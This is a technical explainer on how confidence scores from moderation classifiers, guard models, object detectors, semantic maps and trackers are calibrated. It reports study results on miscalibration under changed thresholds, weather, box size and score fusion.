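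A user who replied to the notice posted the old and new models' scores for a single input. The old model scored harassment and graphic violence at about 0.46 each. The new model scored harassment at 0.89 and graphic violence at 0.18. A site that blocked harassment above 0.5 would have started blocking this input, and a site that blocked graphic violence above 0.4 would have stopped blocking it. One input isn't enough to tell which model was more accurate, and the old scores came with no promise of calibration. Both models' scores are between 0 and 1, so a range check would not have detected the change.

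Developers can guard against such changes by requesting a dated model. OpenAI's *Moderations* reference lists `omni-moderation-2024-09-26` beside `omni-moderation-latest`, a name that OpenAI can point to a new model without developers changing their code. It lists no later dated version, so the promise about thresholds seems not to have been tested yet. The example response in OpenAI's notice also names the model that produced the scores, so downstream software could record the name and raise an alert when it changes. Autoware's classification message has two fields, neither of which is for a model version.

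### How well calibrated are safety classifiers?

Researchers have measured calibration in many openly available guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a prompt or response is unsafe. A guard's score is usually the probability it assigns to the word "unsafe" rather than "safe". In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 guards on seven datasets they had kept out of the training of their own guard. The table shows five of the 13, with AUPRC averaged over six of the datasets because the seventh contains only harmless prompts.

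| Guard | AUPRC | Average ECE | Lowest ECE on a dataset | Highest ECE on a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.138 | 0.032 | 0.269 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.109 | 0.021 | 0.238 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.088 | 0.019 | 0.160 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.095 | 0.025 | 0.266 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.814 | 0.258 | 0.033 | 0.654 |

The best ranker, Qwen3Guard, is only fourth of the five in calibration. LLaDA-Guard is the researchers' own model, so its first place in calibration should be treated with some caution. The variation within each row is more important. All five guards had their lowest ECE on the same dataset, and a vendor that reported only this dataset could advertise any of them as calibrated to within about 3 percentage points. Granite Guardian's 0.654 comes from the harmless prompts, many of which look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito".

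The same researchers also found that a score can depend on something other than the event it is named for. They paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and asked the guards to judge only the response. With the unsafe prompt, the average probability of "unsafe" rose by 0.39 for Qwen3Guard and 0.29 for WildGuard. The scores of two guards with separate templates for judging prompts and responses hardly changed.

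General-purpose language models are also used as moderators. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six of them and four guard models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven benchmarks. The general-purpose models were all overconfident, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 0.126 to 0.368, while the guards averaged about 0.13 on benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data. The overall ECEs do not show how differently some models handled harmful and benign items. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the benign items, so its ECE was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on benign ones. OLMo 2 7B had one of the lowest ECEs, 0.127, but missed 54% of the harmful items.

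Hu divided each general-purpose model's logits by a single fitted constant, a method called temperature scaling, and reduced the models' ECEs by a factor of 2.8 to 6. This correction applies to a population in which half of all items are harmful. By the base-rate formula given earlier, a calibrated score of 0.5 in that population would mean a 5% chance of harm on a site where 5% of items are harmful.

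The wording of the prompt can change what a score means. Hu prompted the models to answer A to flag an item or B to leave it. When Hu swapped the letters without changing the model, OLMo's false alarm rate on a set of moral judgements rose from 3% to 73%, and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%.

Guards that reason before they answer may give scores that are barely usable as probabilities. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared such a guard with one that outputs only a label. The label-only guard had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. The reasoning guard gave 99.8% of inputs a score of practically 0 or 1, probably because the reasoning had settled the verdict before the model wrote it. With false positives limited to 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful items it catches), because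 a threshold can't separate cases that have the same score.

Another approach is to train a second model to estimate whether the guard's decision is right. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested several such models on 13 datasets they had not been trained on. They ranked the guards' decisions well, but the best of them had an ECE of 0.206.

*SafeLens* (2026) describes a video moderation system and reports its calibration in the confidence range that matters for its decisions. A fast classifier decides alone if its confidence is at least 0.9, and otherwise passes the video to a slower model. On validation data, the fast classifier decided 67.4% of videos alone and was right on 94.9% of them. Its overall ECE was 0.054, but the gap of 0.031 between its confidence and its accuracy in the range from 0.9 to 1 is more useful, because it acts alone only in that range.

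### What a field's documentation would have to state

Calling a field a probability is justified only if its documentation specifies the event, the population, the calibration data, the date and the model version. Here is an invented entry for a pedestrian detector.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The box covers at least half of a real pedestrian |
| Population | All boxes scoring above 0.01 in daytime city driving, before tracking |
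| Calibration data | 60,000 hand-labelled boxes from eight cities, none used in training; of those scoring 0.02 to 0.04, 3.1% contained a pedestrian |
| Date | Recorded March to May 2026 |
| Model version | Detector 4.2 with recalibration file 7 |

The description of the population has to state any cutoff the sender applies, because a receiver can't otherwise know which objects are missing. The entry should also list any value with a special meaning, such as 0 for "not checked". The calibration data should include results near the thresholds receivers are likely to use, such as the planner's 2%.

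The model version must cover everything that can alter the score, including a language model's prompt and any recalibration function. When any of these changes, the old measurements no longer justify labelling the score as a probability, and the sender should call the field a score until someone repeats the measurements.

The sender often can't complete such an entry alone. OpenAI can measure calibration on its own test data, but it doesn't know what share of a site's posts are harmful or what that site's rules forbid. The site would have to label a sample of its posts and compare the labels with the scores. Even a complete entry describes only one field, and a receiver that combines several fields would also need data on how often their errors occur together.

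## Why do object detectors' scores differ from how often they are right?

An object detector finds objects and names them. For each object it reports, it outputs a class label, a confidence score and a bounding box, usually described by its centre, width and height. One branch of the network produces the label and score, and another produces the box. The network does this for many overlapping regions at once, so most of its raw boxes lie on empty background or on an object that another box already covers. Software then removes the duplicates and every box that scores below a cut-off.

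The detector usually passes on only the score of the top class and discards the others, as *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) notes. In the earlier example of a box that might be a lamp post or a pedestrian, the planner would receive only the lamp post score. Keeping the other scores might not help much, because *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that each detector's highest score was fairly well calibrated but the rest were not.

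### Correct at what overlap?

A predicted box almost never matches the true box exactly, so a benchmark needs a rule for how closely they must match. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a pedestrian fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The detector's box counts as correct if the benchmark requires an IoU of 0.5, but as a false detection if it requires 0.75.

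How often a detector is right depends on the IoU a box must reach to count as correct, so a single score can't match the different frequencies at two thresholds. Suppose 100 boxes score 0.8, and 80 of them reach an IoU of 0.5 but only 55 reach 0.75. The score is then calibrated at the 0.5 threshold but 25 percentage points too high at 0.75.

Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* using COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. For detectors, the ECE compares the average score in each bin with precision, the share of boxes that are correct. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, had an ECE of 19.2% at an IoU threshold of 0.6 and 32.5% at 0.75, although the boxes and scores were the same. A higher threshold can make an underconfident detector look better calibrated. In *From Black-box to White-box* by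 Schwaiger, Henne and colleagues (2021), the ECE of raw boxes from another detector, RetinaNet, fell from 28.0% at 0.5 to 8.5% at 0.75 because precision dropped closer to the scores.

Overlap is also a harsher test for small objects. If a box is 2 pixels off to one side, the IoU is still 0.90 for a person 40 pixels wide, but only 0.33 for a person 4 pixels wide. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a paper on tiny figures in infrared drone images, argues that IoU becomes unreliable at this size, and trains its detector using a distance measure that does not depend on scale.

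In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) propose dropping the threshold and having the score predict the IoU itself. This gives a receiver more information about how well a box fits, but it makes the score an expected overlap rather than a probability. A score of 0.5 could mean that every box with that score has an IoU of 0.5 with a person, or that half of the boxes fit perfectly and the other half contain nobody. A planner that brakes at a 2% chance of a pedestrian has to distinguish these two cases.

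The two aims conflict in practice. When Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated one detector for the chance of being correct at an IoU of 0.5, its ECE fell from 12.8% to 0.9%, but its error on a measure that also accounts for how well the boxes fit rose from 13.2% to 16.3%.

### What training and duplicate removal do to the scores

Some of the error comes from the training loss. Developers train Faster R-CNN with the log loss, which in theory rewards true probabilities but in practice often produces overconfidence. RetinaNet uses the focal loss, which multiplies the log loss on each example by a factor, usually (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the network gave to the true answer. The factor keeps the huge number of easy background regions from dominating training, but it also means that the true probability no longer gives the lowest loss. For a box that is right 90% of the time, the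 expected focal loss at a score of s is

0.9 × (1 − s)² × (−ln s) + 0.1 × s² × (−ln(1 − s)),

which is lowest when s is about 0.69. Even unlimited data would therefore leave such a box underconfident, and Schwaiger and colleagues did find RetinaNet's raw boxes underconfident.

Deleting duplicate boxes changes calibration again. The standard method, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes other boxes that overlap it by more than a set amount, then repeats with the boxes that remain. Suppose a detector puts nine boxes on each of ten pedestrians and one box on each of ten posters of people, all with a score of 0.9. Of the 100 boxes, 90 are on real people, so the score is calibrated. Suppression leaves one box on each pedestrian and each poster, so only half of the 20 remaining boxes are correct, though all still score 0.9.

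Schwaiger and colleagues saw a similar change in Faster R-CNN's detections of people. Its 37,355 raw boxes had an ECE of 4.6% at an IoU of 0.6. The 4,496 boxes left after suppression were highly overconfident, with an ECE of 9.4%. RetinaNet's scores were too low throughout before suppression, but afterward they were too high below 0.5 and too low above it. Recalibrating the raw boxes first did not help, because suppression then made them overconfident. A developer should therefore recalibrate the boxes that the receiver will get.

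An alternative is to keep the duplicates and lower their scores. Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?*, fit a recalibration function that uses the overlap between boxes to give likely duplicates low scores. They report that this calibrates scores consistently better than suppression followed by ordinary recalibration.

### Errors that depend on position and size

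Küppers and colleagues also found that calibration error depends on a box's position and size. For one detector, R-FCN, the error grew towards the edges of the image. They note that this matters in traffic because a pedestrian who steps out from the roadside first appears at the edge. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes the same pattern, and Schwaiger and colleagues suggest that it occurs because the frame cuts off part of the object.

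Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average. In an invented example, a detector gives 1,000 boxes a score of 0.6 and another 1,000 a score of 0.5, and half the boxes in each group are large.

| Score | Large boxes correct | Small boxes correct | All boxes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 400 of 500 (80%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 60% |
| 0.5 | 350 of 500 (70%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 50% |

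The ECE over all boxes is 0, although every score is off by 20 percentage points once box size is taken into account. The scores also rank the boxes incorrectly. A system that keeps the 1,000 boxes scoring 0.6 gets 600 correct ones, but it would get 750 by keeping the 1,000 large boxes instead. Recalibrating on the score alone can't produce this better ranking, because boxes with the same score would all receive the same new score.

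Benchmarks usually measure a detector's accuracy by average precision (AP). They sort the boxes by score and average the precision over increasing levels of recall, the share of real objects found. In *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*, Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021) prove that expected AP is highest when the order of the scores matches the order of the boxes' true probabilities of being correct. If large and small boxes with the same score have different chances of being correct, AP is lower than it could be.

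Their first attempt to correct this bias lowered accuracy from 40.1 to 35.7. They split a detector's boxes into three size groups and replaced each score with the precision of its bin, but this gave boxes in the same bin tied scores, and some bins had too few boxes to estimate precision reliably. A smoother version that preserved the order within each size group and put equal numbers of boxes in each bin reached 40.4. No detector gained more than 0.6 points, so the bias seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on COCO. However, AP averages over all thresholds, so the loss could be larger at the threshold a planner uses.

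A detector's overall ECE can be low even when its scores are poorly calibrated for boxes of some sizes. After Küppers and colleagues recalibrated a detector called SSD on its scores alone, its ECE was 1.3%, but it was 10.7% when they also binned the boxes by width and height. They warn against comparing such figures directly, since finer bins contain more chance error. But recalibrating on box size as well reduced the 10.7% to 4.7% with the same bins, so most of the gap must have been real miscalibration.

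### Which boxes does the average cover?

A detector's ECE also depends on the score below which the evaluation ignores boxes. Suppose a detector outputs 1,000 boxes with a score of 0.01, of which 1% are correct, and 100 boxes with a score of 0.8, of which 60% are correct. Over all the boxes, the ECE is 100 × 0.2 / 1,100, or 1.8%. If the evaluation counts only boxes that score above 0.3, the ECE is 20%.

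Researchers commonly use a cut-off of 0.3 to keep low-scoring boxes from dominating the results. The results then don't cover scores near 2%, where the planner in the earlier example has to decide. A fixed cut-off also favours some detectors over others. When Kuzucu and colleagues compared five detectors, RS R-CNN had the worst ECE at a cut-off of 0.3 and the best at 0.7.

Kuzucu and colleagues mainly criticize the usual protocol for measuring calibration and accuracy on different boxes. It computes ECE on boxes scoring above 0.3, but AP on the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image, however low their scores. Extra boxes at the bottom of the ranking can add recall without lowering the precision of the boxes above them, so AP is highest with no cut-off. A paper can therefore report good calibration on a short list of boxes and good accuracy on a longer one, although a car's detector has to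 output a single list.

The protocol also made detectors trained with an extra loss term for calibration seem better than detectors recalibrated after training. The best of the first group, Cal-DETR, had an ECE of 8.7% on COCO, against 12.8% for the same type of detector without the extra term. Recalibrating that second detector on a different dataset, as was common practice, raised its ECE to 14.2%, while recalibrating it on held-out COCO images lowered it to 1.3%. Kuzucu and colleagues recommend choosing a cut-off for each detector that balances false boxes, missed objects and poorly fitting boxes, then measuring both accuracy and calibration on the boxes that remain.

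Expected calibration error (ECE) ignores objects that have no box. Suppose a scene contains 100 pedestrians and a detector outputs only ten boxes, all scoring 0.9, nine of which are correct. Its ECE is 0, though it missed 91 people. Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023), in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, call such a detector locally but not globally calibrated. They propose a version of the Brier score that treats each missed object as a real object given a score of 0, which adds 1 to the total. In this example, the ten boxes contribute 0.9 and the missed pedestrians contribute 91.

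Detectors often miss objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) reports that the YOLOv8x detector produced no matching box for between 11% and 18% of the objects in road images, even counting every box that scored at least 0.001. Recalibration can't recover these objects because they have no scores to correct.

### Fog, rain, snow and night

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 images of clear daytime driving and tested them in other conditions without adapting them. Three were from the YOLO family of one-stage detectors, which predict boxes and classes in a single pass. The other two were the two-stage Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which uses a transformer. The table gives each detector's ECE at an IoU of 0.5 and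 the share of its clear-weather accuracy it lost at night.

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Accuracy lost at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2% | 24.4% | 28.4% | 23.7% | 25.6% | 50% |
| DETR | 43.8% | 53.1% | 54.8% | 53.9% | 57.9% | 63% |

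The YOLO detectors lost more than half their accuracy at night while their ECE slightly improved. This is partly because the ECE covers only the boxes a detector outputs, not the objects it misses. For pedestrians, the recall of YOLOv8n, the smallest of the three, fell from 45% in clear weather to 25% at night, but the boxes it did output were about as reliable, with a precision of 69% in clear weather and 73% at night.

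These results do not establish that one-stage detectors are generally better calibrated, because low-scoring false boxes may have lowered YOLO's ECE. Mahin and colleagues do not state the minimum score for including a box in the ECE. Taylor and colleagues used a minimum of 0.001 and got about 153 boxes per image on the dataset from which Mahin and colleagues took their training images, which contain only about 13 labelled objects each. With a similar minimum, more than nine in ten of the YOLO boxes would be false. If most of these scored close to 0, they would pull the ECE towards 0 regardless of calibration at higher scores.

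The DETR model also detected objects poorly even in clear weather, with an AP of 0.28 at an IoU of 0.5, against 0.60 to 0.68 for the YOLO models. Poor training can cause poor calibration. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained a related detector for longer and on larger images of city streets, its ECE fell from 13.8% to 2.9%. They also compared 14 detectors on COCO and found that no type was consistently better calibrated than the others. On their overlap-based measure, transformer detectors had errors of 10.8% to 34.4% before recalibration, and four one-stage detectors had errors of 13.7% to 19.1%. Mahin and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed, so their result is best read as a finding about these five models.

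To measure how weather affects a decision threshold, Taylor and colleagues chose the threshold at which YOLOv8x missed 20% of objects on clear days. At that threshold, it missed 28 to 36% at night. Separate thresholds for night-time conditions brought the misses back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

They then trained a second model to estimate the probability that each box is real, using the detector's internal outputs as well as its score. A user states how many false alarms, λ, are worth accepting to avoid one miss, and the system keeps boxes with a probability of at least 1 / (1 + λ). This is the cost formula from earlier, with a miss counted as λ times as bad as a false alarm. On new images from the dataset it was fitted on, the model's ECE was only 0.11 percentage points.

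In fog images from another dataset, however, 17% of the boxes with an estimated probability near 9.1% were real, almost twice the estimate. A user with λ = 10 has a threshold of 9.1%, so the system would discard boxes just below it. If those boxes were also real 17% of the time, discarding one would be worse than keeping it by an average of 11 × (0.17 − 0.091), or about 0.87 false alarms. The estimated probabilities here were too low, so lowering every score in bad weather as a precaution would have made the error worse.

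### Detectors that work in three dimensions

Many driving systems use detectors that output three-dimensional boxes, because a planner needs to know where an object is on the road. The main recent study of these detectors' calibration, *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026), tested a camera-based detector, PETR, and a lidar-based one, SECOND, on nuScenes, a set of urban driving scenes. In this benchmark, a box counts as correct if its centre is within 2 metres of the true centre. The benchmark uses distance because small three-dimensional boxes often do not overlap at all, but a box can then count as correct even if it places a person on the pavement who is actually in the road.

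Their method adjusts the recalibration of each box according to how similar the object is to those in the training data. Both detectors start with 900 vectors, called queries, which a transformer refines until each describes one possible object. The researchers collected the refined queries that matched real objects in the training data and fitted a density model to those of each class. A low density for a new query indicates that the object it describes is unlike those seen in training.

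Instead of dividing every logit by one constant, T, as in ordinary temperature scaling, the new version divides it by

T × (1 + γ × tanh(s × z)),

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the query's density differs from the average on the calibration data, s is a fitted constant, and γ limits the adjustment. The researchers modified other recalibration methods in similar ways, including isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to frequencies.

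They fitted the recalibration functions on 40% of the nuScenes validation data and tested them on the rest. To test them under distribution shift, they used MultiCorrupt, which applies ten kinds of camera and lidar corruption, each at three levels of severity. They also fitted the camera system on scenes from Boston and tested it in Singapore. The table shows the ECE, averaged over cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.60, with a separate recalibration function for each class.

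| Detector and test data | No recalibration | Isotonic regression | Isotonic regression with density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, ordinary | 8.6% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Camera, corrupted | 13.0% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Camera, Boston to Singapore | 10.1% | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Lidar, ordinary | 15.5% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Lidar, corrupted | 22.5% | 7.1% | 6.9% |

Ordinary recalibration, fitted only on uncorrupted data, produced most of the improvement even under corruption. Adding density reduced the error by a further 0.2 points under corruption and 1.5 points in the move to Singapore. With both recalibration and density, the error on corrupted data was still more than twice as high as on uncorrupted data for the camera and nearly four times as high for the lidar. Giving each class its own recalibration function mattered more than adding density. With one function for all classes, isotonic regression reduced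 the camera detector's error under corruption only from 13.0% to 12.0%.

Two common alternatives did worse on the camera detector than no recalibration. Averaging the outputs of six separately trained networks gave an ECE of 9.1% on ordinary data, and averaging six randomly perturbed runs of one network gave 9.5%. The researchers attribute this to both methods merging boxes from several runs, which in crowded scenes combines boxes that belong to neighbouring objects, such as traffic cones.

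The two detectors also output uncertainties for each box's position, size and direction. These can be used to compute intervals that should contain the true value with a given frequency, such as 90%. For the lidar detector's positions under corruption, the intended and actual frequencies differed by 6.4 percentage points on average. Recalibration reduced the gap to 5.3 points, and adding density reduced it to 4.0. Adding density improved these intervals more than it improved the same detector's confidence scores.

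## What happens when maps, trackers and planners use detector scores?

A robot usually combines detector scores from many images before acting on them. Its camera may record the same chair 50 times as the robot crosses a room, and a map or tracker combines the 50 scores into one estimate for the planner. Small errors in the scores can compound into a large error in that estimate.

### Fifty views of one chair

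A semantic map divides space into small cubes, called voxels, and labels each one that lies on a surface, for example as "chair" or "floor". To build the map, a robot records colour images and the distance to each point. A segmentation network then gives every pixel a score for each class, and the mapping software works out which voxel each pixel shows.

The most common way to combine the scores from successive images is the recursive Bayesian update:

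new map score = old map score × image score / Z,

where Z is the sum of these products over all classes, so that the new scores add up to 1. By Bayes' theorem this is correct if the image scores are true probabilities, every class was equally likely beforehand, and the images' errors are independent.

*On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping* (Marques, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that gives one class 0.51 and another 0.49 in each of 50 nearby views. Each view multiplies the odds by 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04. After 50 views the odds are about 7.4 to 1, so the map's score is 88%. The true probability stays near 51%, because a network that receives almost the same picture 50 times makes almost the same mistake each time. The 88% would be right if the 50 views were independent. If the robot stood still for another 150 images, the map's score would reach 99.97%.

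Multiplication also gives a single bad image too much influence. Suppose three images give "chair" a score of 0.8 and a fourth, spoiled by glare, gives it 0.01. The first three produce odds of 64 to 1, and the fourth divides them by 99, so the map's score for "chair" falls to 0.39, whereas the average of the four scores is 0.60. Morilla-Cabello, Mur-Labadia and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Fusion for Bayesian Semantic Mapping*, warn that the usual methods are vulnerable to such outliers because they assume the network's scores are calibrated.

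### Calibrating the images or the finished map

The obvious fix is to calibrate the segmentation network before building the map. Marques and colleagues tried this with two networks on ScanNet, a collection of indoor scans. They used temperature scaling, fitting its one constant, the temperature, on 21 scenes, and then mapped 100 others with the recursive Bayesian update. They also tried choosing the temperature that made the finished map best calibrated.

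| Network | Temperature fitted on | Error in the images | Error in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segformer | Nothing (raw scores) | 0.124 | 0.451 |
| Segformer | Images | 0.114 | 0.450 |
| Segformer | Finished maps | 0.546 | 0.176 |
| ESANet | Nothing (raw scores) | 0.187 | 0.292 |
| ESANet | Images | 0.159 | 0.294 |
| ESANet | Finished maps | 0.656 | 0.177 |

Calibrating the images hardly changed the maps. Fitting the temperature on finished maps made the maps much better and the images much worse.

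The 50-view example shows why. Dividing the logits by a temperature T is equivalent to raising every score to the power 1/T and rescaling, so it also raises the product of the scores to that power. With T = 50, the map's score returns to 0.51, but each image's score becomes 0.5002. Correcting the map's score this way therefore requires severely underconfident image scores.

However, one temperature can't suit every voxel. If a network gives "chair" a score of 0.9 in each of a series of near-identical views, the map's score with T = 50 is 0.55 after five views and practically 1 after 500. Taking the geometric mean of the scores avoids this because it sets the temperature to each voxel's number of views.

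The errors in the table are useful only for comparing maps. They are measured with what Marques and colleagues call mECE, which averages the calibration errors for each true class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. A perfectly calibrated map can have a high mECE. If a map gives "chair" a probability of 0.7 for a group of voxels, of which 70% are chairs and 30% are tables, its ordinary ECE is 0, but its mECE is 0.5, the average of a 0.3 gap for the chairs and a 0.7 gap for the tables.

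They also compared maps by Brier score and a more standard form of ECE, and found that averaging the scores generally did well. Averaging has the opposite weakness to multiplication. Fifty independent views at 0.6 should leave a robot almost certain, but their average is still 0.6. The researchers therefore trained a method that can multiply scores, average them or do something in between, and that weights each pixel by its distance, viewing angle and predicted class. It usually beat the alternatives on either accuracy or calibration.

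Averaging may also reduce accuracy. On three ScanNet sequences, with a network trained on other data, Morilla-Cabello and colleagues measured the overlap between predicted and true labels, averaged over classes. Averaging scored 20.8, multiplication 25.8, and their own method 30.0. Their method mixes each image's scores with a uniform distribution, which limits the damage from outliers, and gives more weight to an image when 32 randomly perturbed runs of the network agree about it. Mixing alone scored 25.9, so nearly all the gain over multiplication came from the weighting, but the score for televisions fell from 31.9 to 12.6. The test measured only whether the labels were right, so averaging could still be better calibrated.

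There is little evidence so far that a better calibrated map helps a robot do its job. Marques and colleagues tested a simulated robot that had to find a named kind of object in an unfamiliar home. It succeeded in 59.6% of 500 episodes when it applied a threshold to scores from single images, and in 60.4% when it used a map of averaged scores. This difference of four episodes is too small to show that the map helped, since each figure has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. With perfect segmentation, the robot succeeded in 72.4% of episodes, which suggests that wrong labels were the larger problem.

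### Later mapping studies

Later work supports the case against multiplying raw scores. In *uPLAM* (2024), multiplication gave considerably worse uncertainty estimates than evidential fusion, in which the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class and weak evidence changes the map less. *E2-BKI* (2025), another evidential method, had the best Brier scores on two of three outdoor datasets.

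A map can also store scores for properties other than class. *Vision-Language-Motion Maps* (2026) gives each map element a confidence score for whether it is moving. Over 4.8 million pixels, these scores were too high, with an ECE of 0.30, but they ranked moving elements well enough to improve detection. Recalibrating on one dataset reduced the ECE to 0.10 on another. The paper therefore describes the scores as "post-hoc calibratable" and explicitly avoids calling them well calibrated.

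*Belief Consistency Between Foundation-Model Evidence and Geometric Perception in Persistent Robotic Maps* (2026) gives the clearest sign that recalibration alone is not enough. Its system builds a map by accumulating claims about a scene that a general-purpose vision-language model generates. Recalibration reduced the claims' expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.16 to 0.01, but the map's final probabilities still averaged 0.24 where they should have been near 0. When the system also checked each claim against the robot's geometric measurements, the average fell to 0.03. The check helps because it adds a second source of information, whereas repeated claims from the same model may repeat the same error.

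Another option is to measure how wrong the map's scores can get instead of treating them as probabilities. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) takes a set of environments with known labels and finds, for each one, the map's worst error along any path a robot might take. The error is 1 minus the score of the true class. For a 90% guarantee with 20 environments, the method takes the 19th smallest of the 20 worst errors. In a new environment, it counts a class as a possible label if the class's score is at least 1 minus that value. With at least 90% probability, the true labels are among the possible ones throughout the run.

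Here each environment counts as one example, so thousands of images from one building don't count as thousands of independent tests. This requires labeling many environments, and the new environment must come from the same distribution as the labeled ones.

### Does the tracked object exist?

A tracker links detections of the same object from frame to frame. It has to estimate whether the object is real and where it is, and it can use the detector's score for both.

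Küppers (2023), in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, derives a rule for updating the probability that an object exists. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = predicted odds × (odds of the score / odds of the detector's precision).

The predicted odds come from the previous frame, adjusted for objects appearing and leaving. If 60% of the detector's boxes are correct, a box with a calibrated score of 0.6 is no more convincing than an average box, so the rule leaves the predicted odds unchanged.

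If the tracker treats a score of 0.9 from the same detector as a probability, it multiplies the object's odds of being real by 9/1.5 = 6. Starting from 50% and ignoring appearances and departures, three such frames raise the probability that it is real to 99.5%. If only 75% of boxes with that score are correct, each frame should multiply the odds by 3/1.5 = 2, and three frames should give 89%. The tracker would put the chance of a false object at about 1 in 200 when it is 1 in 9. Even 89% is too high if the frames share an error, as when a poster looks like a person in every frame.

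Küppers tested the rule with an overconfident Faster R-CNN detector on driving videos recorded at five frames per second. The tracker discarded any object whose probability of existing fell below 0.3, and the evaluation included only those above 0.5. The table compares raw scores with scores recalibrated using each box's position and size.

| | Raw scores | Recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| ECE of the existence probability | 0.174 | 0.070 |
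| Tracking accuracy | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| False objects per frame | 3.06 | 1.41 |
| Missed objects per frame | 3.16 | 3.88 |
| Identity switches per object | 2.23 | 1.64 |
| Objects followed for over 80% of their path | 38.2% | 26.6% |

Recalibration clearly improved tracking accuracy, which is 1 minus the ratio of errors to real objects and counts missed and false objects equally. It removed 1.65 false objects per frame but added 0.72 misses, so it helps only if a miss is less than 2.3 times as bad as a false object. In the earlier braking example, a miss is 50 times as bad, so the recalibrated tracker would do more harm than the original there.

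Recalibration lowered the overconfident scores while the thresholds stayed at 0.3 and 0.5, so more real objects fell below them and were missed. Küppers suggests changing the threshold to recover these objects. Raising the threshold on the raw scores might also have produced some of the gain in accuracy. The tracker's cut-off of 0.3 would also prevent the planner from applying its own threshold of 2%, as the Autoware detector's cut-off did.

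Fixed thresholds also cause errors in trackers that use uncalibrated scores. *Online Multi-Object Tracking with Historical Appearance Matching and Scene Adaptive Detection Filtering* (2018) compared a video from a static camera, where detection scores were high on average, with one from a moving camera in bright light, where they were low. A threshold that worked for the first video discarded many real people in the second. The paper instead sets the threshold from the mean and spread of scores in the last ten frames. This method adapts to the scores but doesn't measure how often they are right. In a street with no people, where every box is false and has a low score, the threshold could therefore fall far enough to let false boxes through.

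### Where is it?

Most trackers estimate position with a Kalman filter, which predicts where an object should be and then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. In one dimension, the fraction it moves is

K = P / (P + R),

where P is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the measurement, also called measurement noise. If the two are equal, the filter moves halfway.

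Many trackers reduce R, the assumed measurement noise, when the detector's score is high. *SCTracker* (2023) multiplies R by 1 − score². If R and P, the uncertainty of the prediction, started equal, a box that scores 0.6 would move the estimate 61% of the way to the measurement, and one that scores 0.9 would move it 84%. A score of 1 would move it all the way, so the prediction would be discarded. *Deep LG-Track* (2025) also raises the noise as the score falls, and *Easy-Poly* (2025), a tracker for three-dimensional driving data, uses the score to weight the filter's update directly.

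These formulas depend on the scores' numerical values, not just their ranking. Doubling every logit would raise a score of 0.8 to 0.94 and reduce SCTracker's measurement noise from 0.36R to 0.11R without making the boxes any more accurate.

Calibrating the score would not make the formula right either, because a class score doesn't measure how accurately the box is placed. A detector can correctly give a high score to a person half hidden by a parked car even when it is unclear where the person's box should end. In *UTrack*, Solano-Carrillo, Sattler and colleagues (2024) make this objection and measure the position error separately. They use the variance of the overlapping boxes that a detector usually produces for each object, before it removes duplicates, as the measurement noise. With this addition, a baseline tracker outperformed the existing methods they considered on their most complex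 dataset.

A detector's score can still indicate how accurate a position is if the conditions that lower the score also make the position less accurate. *Integrated Detection and Tracking Based on Radar Range-Doppler Feature* (2025) argues that this happens in radar, because a noisy signal both lowers the score and blurs the measurement. Its tracker, which assumes more measurement noise as the score falls, did better than one that assumes fixed noise. A developer could check this assumption by comparing scores with position errors on recorded data.

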